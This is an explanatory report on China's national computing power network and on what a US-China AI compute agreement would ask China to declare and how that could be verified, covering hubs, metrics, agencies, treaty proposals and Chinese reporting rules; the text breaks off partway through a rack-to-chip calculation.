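# China's national computing power network and the oversight of AI compute

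## What is China's national computing power network?

China's national computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a state-coordinated system of data centers, fiber links between them, and software that monitors their capacity and matches it with users. In an interview in 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府办公室's *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), officials of the National Data Administration, the central agency for data infrastructure, define it as digital infrastructure for scheduling and operating all kinds of computing resources nationwide.

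The builders of China's national computing power network often compare it to the power grid. In Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), the engineer Gao Wen says that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that, unlike a power grid, the network carries data and computing tasks, not computing power itself. Because the chips stay in one place, they are easier to count, even when their users are in another province.

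### Chips, operations and racks

A data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network connections that keep them running. Its value for AI depends on its chips. An ordinary processor (CPU) works quickly through a varied list of instructions, while an AI chip does an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what a neural network needs. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those Nvidia sells. Developers use them to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers by running data through it, and then to run the trained models for users. "Compute" means either processing capacity or the amount of processing done.

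Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. National totals are given in PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) and EFLOPS (a thousand PFLOPS). Chinese officials often shorten PFLOPS to "P".

A FLOPS figure means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, compares three formats. FP64 uses 64 bits and is exact, slow and rare in AI; FP32 is in between; FP16 is coarser, faster and well suited to AI. On many chips, each halving of the bits at least doubles the speed, so the same data centre can have several correct FLOPS figures. China's target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS, which Hanso reads as an FP32 figure. For June 2026, officials reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity, which *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成*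 (崔, 2026) gives at FP16. The second figure is about seven times the first, but part of the difference comes from the change in precision.

The two figures also differ in scope, because the 300 covered compute of all kinds. Chinese statistics divide the total in three. The glossary of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued with five other bodies, simply adds the parts together:

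Compute = Compute (general) + Compute (intelligent) + Compute (super)

General compute runs on CPUs and serves websites, databases and office software. Intelligent compute runs on GPUs and other specialized chips and serves AI. Supercomputing traditionally means scientific simulation. The glossary doesn't specify a numerical precision for any of the three terms, although supercomputers are usually rated at FP64 and AI chips at FP16 or lower. The categories also overlap. According to 新华社's *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), the core node of the national "supercomputing internet" in Zhengzhou runs tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards. Intelligent computing centers also run on accelerators.

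The standard rack is an older unit that measures equipment power, regardless of which chips are used. One standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so a single cabinet of AI servers that draws 50 kilowatts counts as 20. *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022) reports that Qingyang, a city in Gansu province, planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023. *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026) puts the number in use in June 2026 at 15.56 million. That is about 39 gigawatts of equipment, but the figure doesn't show whether the equipment stores photographs or trains models.

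### How a siting plan became a network

Chinese data centers were mostly built near their users. In 2023, about 80 percent of those in operation were still in the provinces with the main internet exchanges and in the big, rich cities nearby, according to 环球网's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). Land, power and maintenance cost more there. Companies and local governments had mostly built for their own needs, which Science and Technology Daily says resulted in "computing silos" with scattered resources and differing standards.

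The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency, announced a remedy with three other bodies in May 2021. Their hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, calls for the central government to coordinate where data centers are built, along with policy on land, water, electricity and networks. One stated aim is to prevent a rush into the business and a mismatch between supply and demand. At this stage, the policy mainly concerned where to build data centers.

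In February 2022 the government approved eight hubs and ten data center clusters and launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算), the project that steers data centers into them. Sun Wei, an NDRC official, likened it to the schemes that carry southern water north and western electricity east, China Daily reported. Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, told 杨 and 何 that the project began partly as a way to cut vacancy in inland data centers. The ministry's action plan of October 2023 still called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was occupied.

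In December 2023, the NDRC, the newly founded National Data Administration and three other authorities issued implementation opinions on an integrated network (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023). The emphasis moved from choosing sites to connecting them. Officials at the data administration described a national system of scheduling platforms linked to regional, provincial and city ones. By 2025, the hubs were to supply most of the country's compute and draw at least 80 percent of their power from green sources, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*.

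MIIT followed in May 2025 with an interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, which provides for a uniform identifier for each computing resource, encoding its owner, industry, location, type and specifications. The plan calls for the leading providers' public compute to be connected nationwide by the end of 2026, and for the country's public compute as a whole to basically follow common standards by 2028. It does not define "public", but the natural reading is capacity offered to outside customers, which would exclude a cluster that a company keeps for training its own models.

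The network became a higher national priority in late April 2026, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, listed it among six networks for the country to plan and build. The other five are water, the new power grid, next-generation communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. In 经济日报's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026), the economist Zhu Keli puts the year's investment in the six networks and related fields at more than 7 trillion yuan.

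In September, MIIT set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The target is part of the ministry's plan for the information and communications sector under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which also foresees a cumulative 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure. If the target uses FP16, as the June 2026 count does, capacity would grow about 4.5-fold in four and a half years, or roughly 40 percent a year. That looks modest given that capacity had just grown by 177 percent in twelve months.

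### Eight hubs, ten clusters, three zones

Officials abbreviate the layout to "8+10+3". A hub is a region that the central government has designated for data centers, and a cluster is the particular area within it where they concentrate. Hanso's map shows the following:

| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan |
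| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The "3" stands for zones of computing-electricity coordination, which means planning and running data centers together with the wind and solar plants that feed them. The NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, used the formula at a briefing in June 2026 but apparently did not name the zones, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). Pilot projects have run in several of the eight hubs and in Qinghai and Xinjiang, two western regions outside them, according to 经济日报's *算电协同助力算力网建设* (2026). 杨 and 张 (2026) report in *算电协同（上）* that a 360-megawatt wind and solar plant at Horinger supplies a data center over its own line and covers 43 percent of the center's electricity.

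The main reason to put data centers in western China is electricity, which makes up 70 to 80 percent of operating costs in some projects. Inner Mongolia sells green power at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and its climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Western wind and solar farms have also had more power than transmission lines can carry, and nearby data centers can use the surplus.

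Using distant data centers also adds delay and line rental costs. Li Chao put the network delay from any province to the eight hubs at under 20 milliseconds, which is short enough for most work but not all. Remote surgery needs low delay, while film rendering and the training of large models can tolerate more, an official working on the network's standards told People's Daily. Carmaker Changan, in Chongqing, already trains its self-driving models on 2,000 PFLOPS of computing power in Xinjiang. The training of large models, which an AI agreement would most likely cover, is therefore also among the easiest work for China to send west.

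Rental was long the weaker part of the network. According to Hanso, a private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, enough to offset much of the saving on electricity, and many western sites stored data more than they processed it. AI has since changed this in at least some places. Qingyang, which had no large server halls in 2021, had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power by the end of 2025.

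By March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's intelligent compute. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the figure does not show how much compute had gone west.

### Who does what

The NDRC sets the overall layout and coordinates other ministries. The National Data Administration, which opened in 2023 under the NDRC, runs the project day to day and is developing a national platform for monitoring and scheduling. MIIT regulates the telecom industry, writes the interconnection rules and has its own monitoring platform. MIIT's authority overlaps with that of the NDRC and the National Data Administration, and both sides refer to a single national network.

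Provinces turn the plans into sites, permits and local targets. In several hubs a senior provincial official leads the working group. Chongqing's government aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS of intelligent compute available for scheduling by 2027, according to 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). The government also supports companies that help build bases in Xinjiang "in a market-oriented way", so Chongqing is looking for capacity further west even though it is itself a hub.

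Three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, provide much of the physical network and are among the largest investors in the hubs. They own data centers as well as telecom lines. China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers and also runs a scheduling platform.

Private companies build inside the same clusters. Hanso lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance among the investors, along with several banks and one American firm, Amazon Web Services, in Ningxia. These companies buy their own chips and decide what to run on them. Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not get enough GPUs. Asked about the national network in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (杨, 2026), Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, called matching tasks to machines a very complex optimization problem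 and said the answer was to make good use of one's own capacity. On the same newspaper page, Fang Lei, who speaks for a smaller compute provider, welcomes the fast state-backed links but argues that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, since they care most about cost.

### Coordinated, without a single owner

Official texts are largely compatible with that view. Under an earlier plan for greener data centers and 5G, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求 推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, the government guides and the market leads. The 2025 interconnection plan calls for a "market-led, government-promoted" effort. At the June 2026 briefing, Li Chao went further, saying that market forces would play the decisive role in construction, while the NDRC and other departments coordinated and guided.

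The telecom operators in this market compete for customers, but the state owns them, and Hanso notes that central funds and very long-term treasury bonds help pay for national data infrastructure. The word "market" is still partly accurate, because nobody owns the network as one system and no single office can yet assign work to all its chips. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's own scheduling platform, sees two open questions: whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority at all, and how the participants should share the benefits. Li Chao conceded that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling still need a breakthrough. For now, the state's power over the network comes from planning, standards, money and information, and information matters most directly for oversight from abroad.

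An international agreement on AI would probably require states to declare their compute and let others check the declaration. Such a declaration might be easier to make, and easier for other governments to verify, if a state already locates, labels and monitors its data centers. But China's network might mainly strengthen the state's control at home and leave outsiders to rely on what the government chose to show them.

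## What would a compute agreement ask China to declare?

No international agreement yet requires states to declare their AI compute, so the details must come from researchers' proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, which is more than either government is considering, but its rules for declaring chips could also serve a much milder agreement.

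A declaration is a state's formal statement to the other parties of what compute it has and how it uses it. Verification is how the other parties check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing the agreement covers. If China declared 20,000 chips at a site in Gansu and inspectors counted 20,000 there, that entry would be correct, but the declaration would be incomplete if another 20,000 chips sat in an unlisted building elsewhere. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites. Completeness is harder to test because they don't know where to look for undeclared chips.

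### What the declaration would contain

Under the draft treaty, each state has 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second at FP16, or just under one PFLOPS. Chongqing's target of 100,000 PFLOPS would therefore be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, if the city also counts at FP16.

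A full declaration would probably cover the following:

| Item | What the state would declare | What it would be good for |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Location of every facility with covered chips | Inspectors know where to go |
| Owners | Who owns the chips at each site | Other parties can follow sales and transfers |
| Chips | Type, number and serial numbers | Inspectors can count a random sample |
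| Interconnection | Links between the chips | Fast links let many chips train one model together |
| Power | Electricity supply and use | A mismatch with the chip count would raise questions |
| Large training runs | Expected size and content, before the start | Other parties learn what the chips are for |

The entries on sites, chips and interconnection follow the register that Scher and colleagues propose. The entry on ownership comes from an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which proposes a registry that a central regulator updates whenever chips change owners. The draft treaty's list does not include power, but several verification methods compare a data center's electricity use with the work its operator claims to have done.

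States would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction.

The draft treaty would require a state to report any training run above 10²² operations before it began, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total number of operations. Sixteen H100s could do 10²² operations in about a week. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, so China could not repeat it.

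Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four set thresholds. The ceilings on a single training run vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The cluster size that requires a license or monitoring ranges from 16 to about 1,000 H100-equivalents. With a threshold of 16, three ordinary AI servers in the same building would count, so China would have to declare many university and company server rooms. With a threshold of about 1,000, it could leave most of those out.

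### A working example

A less restrictive agreement might only require countries to declare large training runs in advance. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines such an agreement between the United States and China. They could train models as large as they liked, but a run above a set size would break the agreement if it was undeclared or unmonitored. Each country would oblige its AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

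Suppose the threshold were 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese company planned a run of that size in Inner Mongolia, on 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed, the run would take almost five months. Before it began, Beijing would tell Washington the run's location, dates, chips and size. American monitors would then want to know whether the run matched this description, and whether another company had started an undeclared run or split one among several sites so that no part looked large.

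Daley expects monitors to seek information about chip inventories, the links between chips, utilization, network traffic and the training work. Much of this is secret for commercial or military reasons. The information must also arrive quickly, because the other side gets no warning if the secretariat discovers a training run only after the company has trained and copied the model.

Deciding how much checking is enough is partly a political judgment. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

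A training compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. They can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which involves no new training run to declare.

### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That means keeping declared chips within the rules, monitoring new chips, and finding hidden capacity.

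They think the means of controlling declared chips already exist. Inspectors can stay on site with cameras and meters, and experts can rerun parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. A lower threshold makes this method more expensive, because more facilities need monitoring, but not useless.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the small number of suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. This is less reassuring in China's case, because China is trying to make its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve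 humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under license. Monitors would therefore need access to Chinese factories too. Under the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, any factory that monitors cannot track must stop production.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden capacity to be the first task to fail. As algorithms improve, an agreement has to lower its compute threshold to keep covering the same abilities, so smaller clusters begin to matter. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s need almost ten months to perform 10²⁷ operations, while 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary buildings.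 If a state is deliberately hiding its facilities, they cannot rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

If monitors can track every new chip, they only need to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins. The first declaration therefore matters most, because chips missing from it could stay hidden for years. An existing national register could help if the other side had some reason to trust it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

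### Six layers of verification

A registered chip can also do undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between unreported use of known data centers and the use of hidden ones. Verifiers would have to rule out both and confirm that the declared work was what the operator claimed and followed the rules. The report covers large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months, and describes six "layers" of verification.

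One layer uses security features inside the chips to log what the chips do. This could give the most detailed evidence, but verifiers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. That trust might be missing when American inspectors check Huawei chips or Chinese inspectors check Nvidia chips.

Two layers use separate devices, network taps and sensors. Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange so that verifiers can compare it with the declared work. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, and verifiers check whether the declared jobs account for the measured total. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centers without replacing millions of chips.

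The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could begin using them with relatively little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government planning to cheat would presumably choose staff it trusts.

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. For now, they expect a determined state could get around the chip features and the separate devices. Work on these continues, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for recording a cluster's traffic that would give verifiers raw evidence of how its operator used the chips, though it does not address undeclared compute.

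Scher and Thiergart describe how such evidence could add up to a proof. An operator records what its chips did, verifiers confirm as much of the record as they can, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. Even a small gap in the record can leave room for one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of peak speed needs about 700,000, or roughly a tenth of them.

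### Why a centralized network looks promising

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, which they think a state could hide too easily. In their simpler approach, each state first reports its data centers and the number of AI chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. Cameras then monitor whether the chips are moved. The technology for this is available today. A more advanced approach would verify each chip's location through timed signals exchanged between the chip and servers around the world, but chips secure enough for that are at least two years away. They need to be secure because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

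With either approach, verification is easier if the chips are in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving them into a small number of monitored facilities, where companies could still own them and use them remotely. The later draft treaty makes this consolidation compulsory. It also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and it lets the treaty's technical body demand further consolidation.

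China seems to have done part of this already, since most of its intelligent compute is in the eight hubs. But each hub covers a whole region, and inspectors would need to know the specific buildings. The hubs also contain many ordinary servers, which the draft treaty would keep separate from AI chips where possible.

One advantage of consolidation, according to Scher and colleagues, is that other states could more easily disable chips in a few known places if a government broke the agreement. Chinese planners would probably see that military vulnerability as a reason to spread the chips out.

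### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about declaring compute. They agreed to hold a dialogue after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Reuters reported in September that the opening meeting would be the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

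When President Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's term for AI, would meet by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

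The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI models. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions compute declarations, nor does Berkowitz's summary of the September outcome.

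Even some advocates of slowing AI development have not asked for such declarations yet. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes five results for the talks, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a working group on pacing, but it does not propose a register of chips. The AI company Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, but Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

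Verification is meant to let states check whether their rivals are limiting AI too. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI without such checks. They also argue that arms control shows even enemies can cooperate against extreme shared risks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

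In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander oppose that goal. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its actions depend on the other's. Red lines might come later, once there is some trust. Their example is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that each side favored for its own reasons. They also recall that the US sent technical experts to the AI talks in Geneva that year, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

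This approach suits measures that each government would take anyway. But a detailed compute declaration gives away secrets, and neither side is likely to make one unless the other does too. Daley adds that a country with a large lead may see no benefit in warning its rival if it expects the lead to last. This may already be a problem, because Bessent has said that American AI companies need to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models.

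Some of the groundwork could start without an agreement. Daley wants engineers and scientists to test what monitoring systems can detect and what information they leak before governments settle their positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Such joint tests could be part of the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose, since neither government would have to reveal its own compute to take part.

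## What must Chinese data centers already report to the state?

Chinese companies already report much of what a compute declaration would contain, but to several agencies with different purposes. They register their sites with MIIT, they counted their chips for a national census in 2025, and they report their electricity use to energy inspectors. These duties are national but easiest to trace in Shanghai, where the city's industry regulator, the Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会), publishes its instructions to companies. Other provinces may apply the same rules less thoroughly.

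### The registration system

In January 2025, companies in Shanghai had one week to register each of their computing centers with more than 100 standard racks on the China Computing Power Platform, MIIT's national system for registering and monitoring compute. The city's notice, *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025), implemented a nationwide MIIT survey for 2024. A hundred standard racks hold 250 kilowatts of equipment, so the threshold covers fairly small sites.

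The survey for 2023 used the same threshold, but companies still submitted stamped paper forms as well as electronic ones, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2024). It had separate forms for data centers in use, under construction and planned, and a fourth for "edge" data centers, which are small sites close to their users. An official glossary from Beijing, *名词解释* (2022), caps edge sites at 100 standard racks, so the survey threshold is roughly the upper size limit for an edge site.

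Provinces also run their own branches of the platform. Henan's branch could register and monitor facilities by September 2024 and covered 84 computing centers, according to 环球网's *中国算力平台(河南)将在2024中国算力大会上正式开通* (2024). Such a register lists individual sites, which inspectors would need to know and a national total doesn't show.

### The 2025 census

Three months after the Shanghai survey, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a more detailed, national census of compute. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) passed the order to the city's telecom operators, cloud companies and data center owners in its *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025). They had to describe their facilities as of midnight on March 31, 2025, including those under construction or planned. The commission signed the notice on April 17 and asked for answers by April 22.

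Companies had to report:

- investment, construction and operation
- computing resources and total capacity
- the number of chips, and the share of them made in China
- the number of standard racks, and the share in use
- design energy efficiency and the share of green power

The chip count is the most valuable item here, because racks and kilowatts only show how much equipment a building could hold. The domestic share is also useful because it can be used to work out the number of foreign chips. A company that reports 10,000 chips, 60 percent of them Chinese, has 4,000 foreign ones. The United States could compare the national total of foreign chips with what American companies have sold. That comparison might also expose chips that reached China in violation of American export controls, which gives Beijing and the companies a reason not to share the figures.

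Rack occupancy is the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. A rack full of idle chips can count as in use as long as the machines are switched on and functioning, so a high occupancy rate doesn't show that the chips are being used.

In Shanghai the census covered general and intelligent computing but not supercomputing, so it may have missed the AI chips that some supercomputing centers run.

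The company bore primary responsibility for its figures and normally could not change them after submission. The commission promised a system for tracing bad data and holding people to account, but the notice specifies no penalty for a false answer.

The secrecy clause is stricter. Companies had to protect the census data at every stage and were not to leak or sell it to any institution, organization or individual. The commission would deal "severely" with violations, though the notice again specifies no penalty. Read literally, the clause bars companies from showing their census returns to foreign governments or inspectors. But the ban binds the companies, and the central government could presumably lift it or declare the figures itself.

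It is unclear whether the three agencies repeated the census in 2026. MIIT has been moving toward automatic collection. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of compute in all 31 provinces and at key companies by the end of the year, according to 环球网's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026). By September all 31 provincial platforms had connected to the national one. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) also acknowledged that the lack of a clear picture of the country's resources had been a problem in recent years, so the earlier surveys evidently had not provided one.

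Any one-time count also goes out of date quickly. 中国电子报 (2026) puts the number of standard racks in use at 14.45 million at the end of March 2026, and 邵 reports 15.56 million for June, an increase of about 2.8 gigawatts of equipment in one quarter. An annual survey looks slow at that pace, so the draft treaty's rule that states update their registers every 90 days seems reasonable.

### What energy inspectors see

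A data center's electricity use is harder to misstate than its chip count, because the power company also has a record of it. Chinese regulators inspect large data centers under the Energy Conservation Law, partly on paper and partly on site. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) applies these inspections to Shanghai facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts of equipment. Larger projects in China also need an energy review before construction, which tells officials the site's expected electricity use.

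The form that companies fill in is public and appears in MIIT's handbook for inspectors, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024). Companies give their name and ownership, the data center's address and opening date, and whether they rent out racks, sell computing services or use the center themselves. They also report the number of racks and devices, the proportions of CPU and GPU servers, and the equipment's main use. The form's examples of uses include AI training and AI inference (running trained models). Companies attach a floor plan and a power supply diagram, and name the substations that feed the site.

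The largest part concerns electricity. For each month the company reports how much the whole site used and how much went to the computing equipment. Dividing the first figure by the second gives power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of a data center's efficiency:

PUE = total electricity ÷ electricity used by computing equipment

A site that uses 12 million kilowatt-hours, of which 10 million reach the servers, has a PUE of 1.2. The other 2 million go mostly to cooling and losses in the power supply.

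Inspectors first check the report for gaps and contradictions. On site, they examine the meters, compare the reported figures with original records and bills, and recalculate the PUE. They can copy or photograph documents as evidence, and the inspectors and the company's manager both sign the findings. A summary goes to the province and then to MIIT.

Of the reporting channels described here, only this one has rules that provide for officials to visit the building. Their checklist covers meters, energy records, PUE and energy management, so they don't need to count the chips. The electricity data could still help check a chip count. Ten thousand H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each, would use roughly 9.4 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month at full load. If the servers at a site with 10,000 declared H100s used twice that, the declaration would be incomplete. A low reading would prove much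 less, since idle chips use little power.

MIIT wants to inspect all computing facilities covered by the program during 2026 and 2027, China Electronics News (中国电子报) reports. Local regulators must publish the names of violators and are to work toward a system in which several agencies jointly punish the same company. Shanghai's 2026 rules forbid companies to conceal, forge, alter or invent data. For wasteful energy use, the handbook provides for a written recommendation. Neither the handbook nor the Shanghai notices specify the amount of any fine.

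This system makes lists of facilities public, which is odd given the secrecy around the census. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) lists 94 computing facilities above 800 racks, together with their operators, and separately lists 17 more for closer inspection. The lists include SenseTime's AI computing center and buildings that belong to Tencent and Alibaba projects. They don't give addresses, rack counts or chip counts, but a foreign analyst could use them to look up more than a hundred facilities by name.

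The lists also have separate entries for five buildings in a single China Telecom park. If the 800-rack threshold applies to each building separately, three neighboring buildings with 700 racks each would escape inspection, although together they could hold about 4,000 H100s. A compute agreement would need to count such buildings as one site, at least where fast links connect them.

### Company totals

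The state also collects totals for whole companies and laboratories. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) sets up an annual survey, valid until January 2028, that is mainly about data but includes some questions on compute. Centrally owned state companies, banks and data service firms report their total computing capacity and the share of their servers built for AI. National laboratories and other leading state laboratories report how much compute they own, how much they rent, and how many large models they have built.

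The figure for rented computing power is unusual because the user reports it. If a laboratory rented 500 PFLOPS from a cloud company, the rental should appear in both the laboratory's answer and the company's records, and officials could compare the two.

The survey covers companies outside the information industry if they earn more than 100 million yuan a year and have built their own computing center, data center or private cloud storage. However, their form has no field for computing capacity, so a carmaker with a large training cluster could complete it without giving the cluster's size. Defense companies with secret names get no general exemption and must enter the name they use in public.

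The survey is conducted under the Statistics Law, which requires respondents to answer truthfully and completely. It also forbids anyone to disclose answers that would identify a respondent, or to use them for anything except statistics. The government could publish the national totals, but it could not include a company's answers in an international declaration without changing the law or collecting the information again in another way.

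### Identifiers for shared capacity

The interconnection system gives compute something like a product code. MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan covers general, intelligent and supercomputing resources, as well as virtual machines and software interfaces. The codes are used to register, connect, measure and sell capacity. Each code identifies a pool of resources, so it can represent many chips, and the chips in the pool can change.

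A supplier gets its code through a node, which is a service platform for a region or an industry. Each node must obtain unique codes from the national node before its capacity can join the network and the market, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会 and 上海市通信管理局's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026). MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by the autumn of 2026. One of the few specific penalties in these notices bars an organization from reapplying to run an industry node in Shanghai if it submits false documents in its application.

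Customers can see some of the information. In July 2024, a research institute under MIIT launched an earlier interconnection platform that let users search for providers and see how many GPU cards and servers each had, how well the hardware performed and how busy it was, according to cnfin.com's *算力互联公共服务平台发布，数字经济产业再添助力* (2024).

Reporting through computing platforms mostly covers companies that want to sell computing power. *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (上海市数据局 and 上海市通信管理局, 2026) invites suppliers to apply to join Shanghai's city platform and requires those that join to report the type and scale of their resources. A company that keeps a cluster for training its own models has little reason to apply. It still has to register any site with more than 100 racks, because the registration rule makes no exception for private use.

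### How many chips fit under the lines?

To compare the Chinese thresholds with those in treaty proposals, one has to turn racks into chips. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. With its share of the server's other processors, memory, fans and network equipment, the figure is about 1.3 kilowatts, so:

number of H100s ≈ standard racks × 2.5 ÷ 1.3

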